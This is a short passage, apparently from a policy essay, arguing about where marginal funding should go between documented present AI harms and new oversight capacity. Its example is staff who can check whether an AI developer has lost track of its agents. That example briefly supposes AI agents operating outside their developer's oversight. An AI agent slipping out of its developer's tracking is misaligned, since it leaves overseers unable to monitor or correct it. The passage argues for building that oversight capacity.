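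The premises support this milder conclusion fairly well. Present harms are better documented, and many have known remedies that are underused. It is harder to say where the next million dollars should go, because that depends on what earlier money has bought. If a country has 1,000 fraud investigators and nobody who can tell whether an AI developer has lost track of its agents, the first few people hired to check for that may well do more good than another ten investigators.
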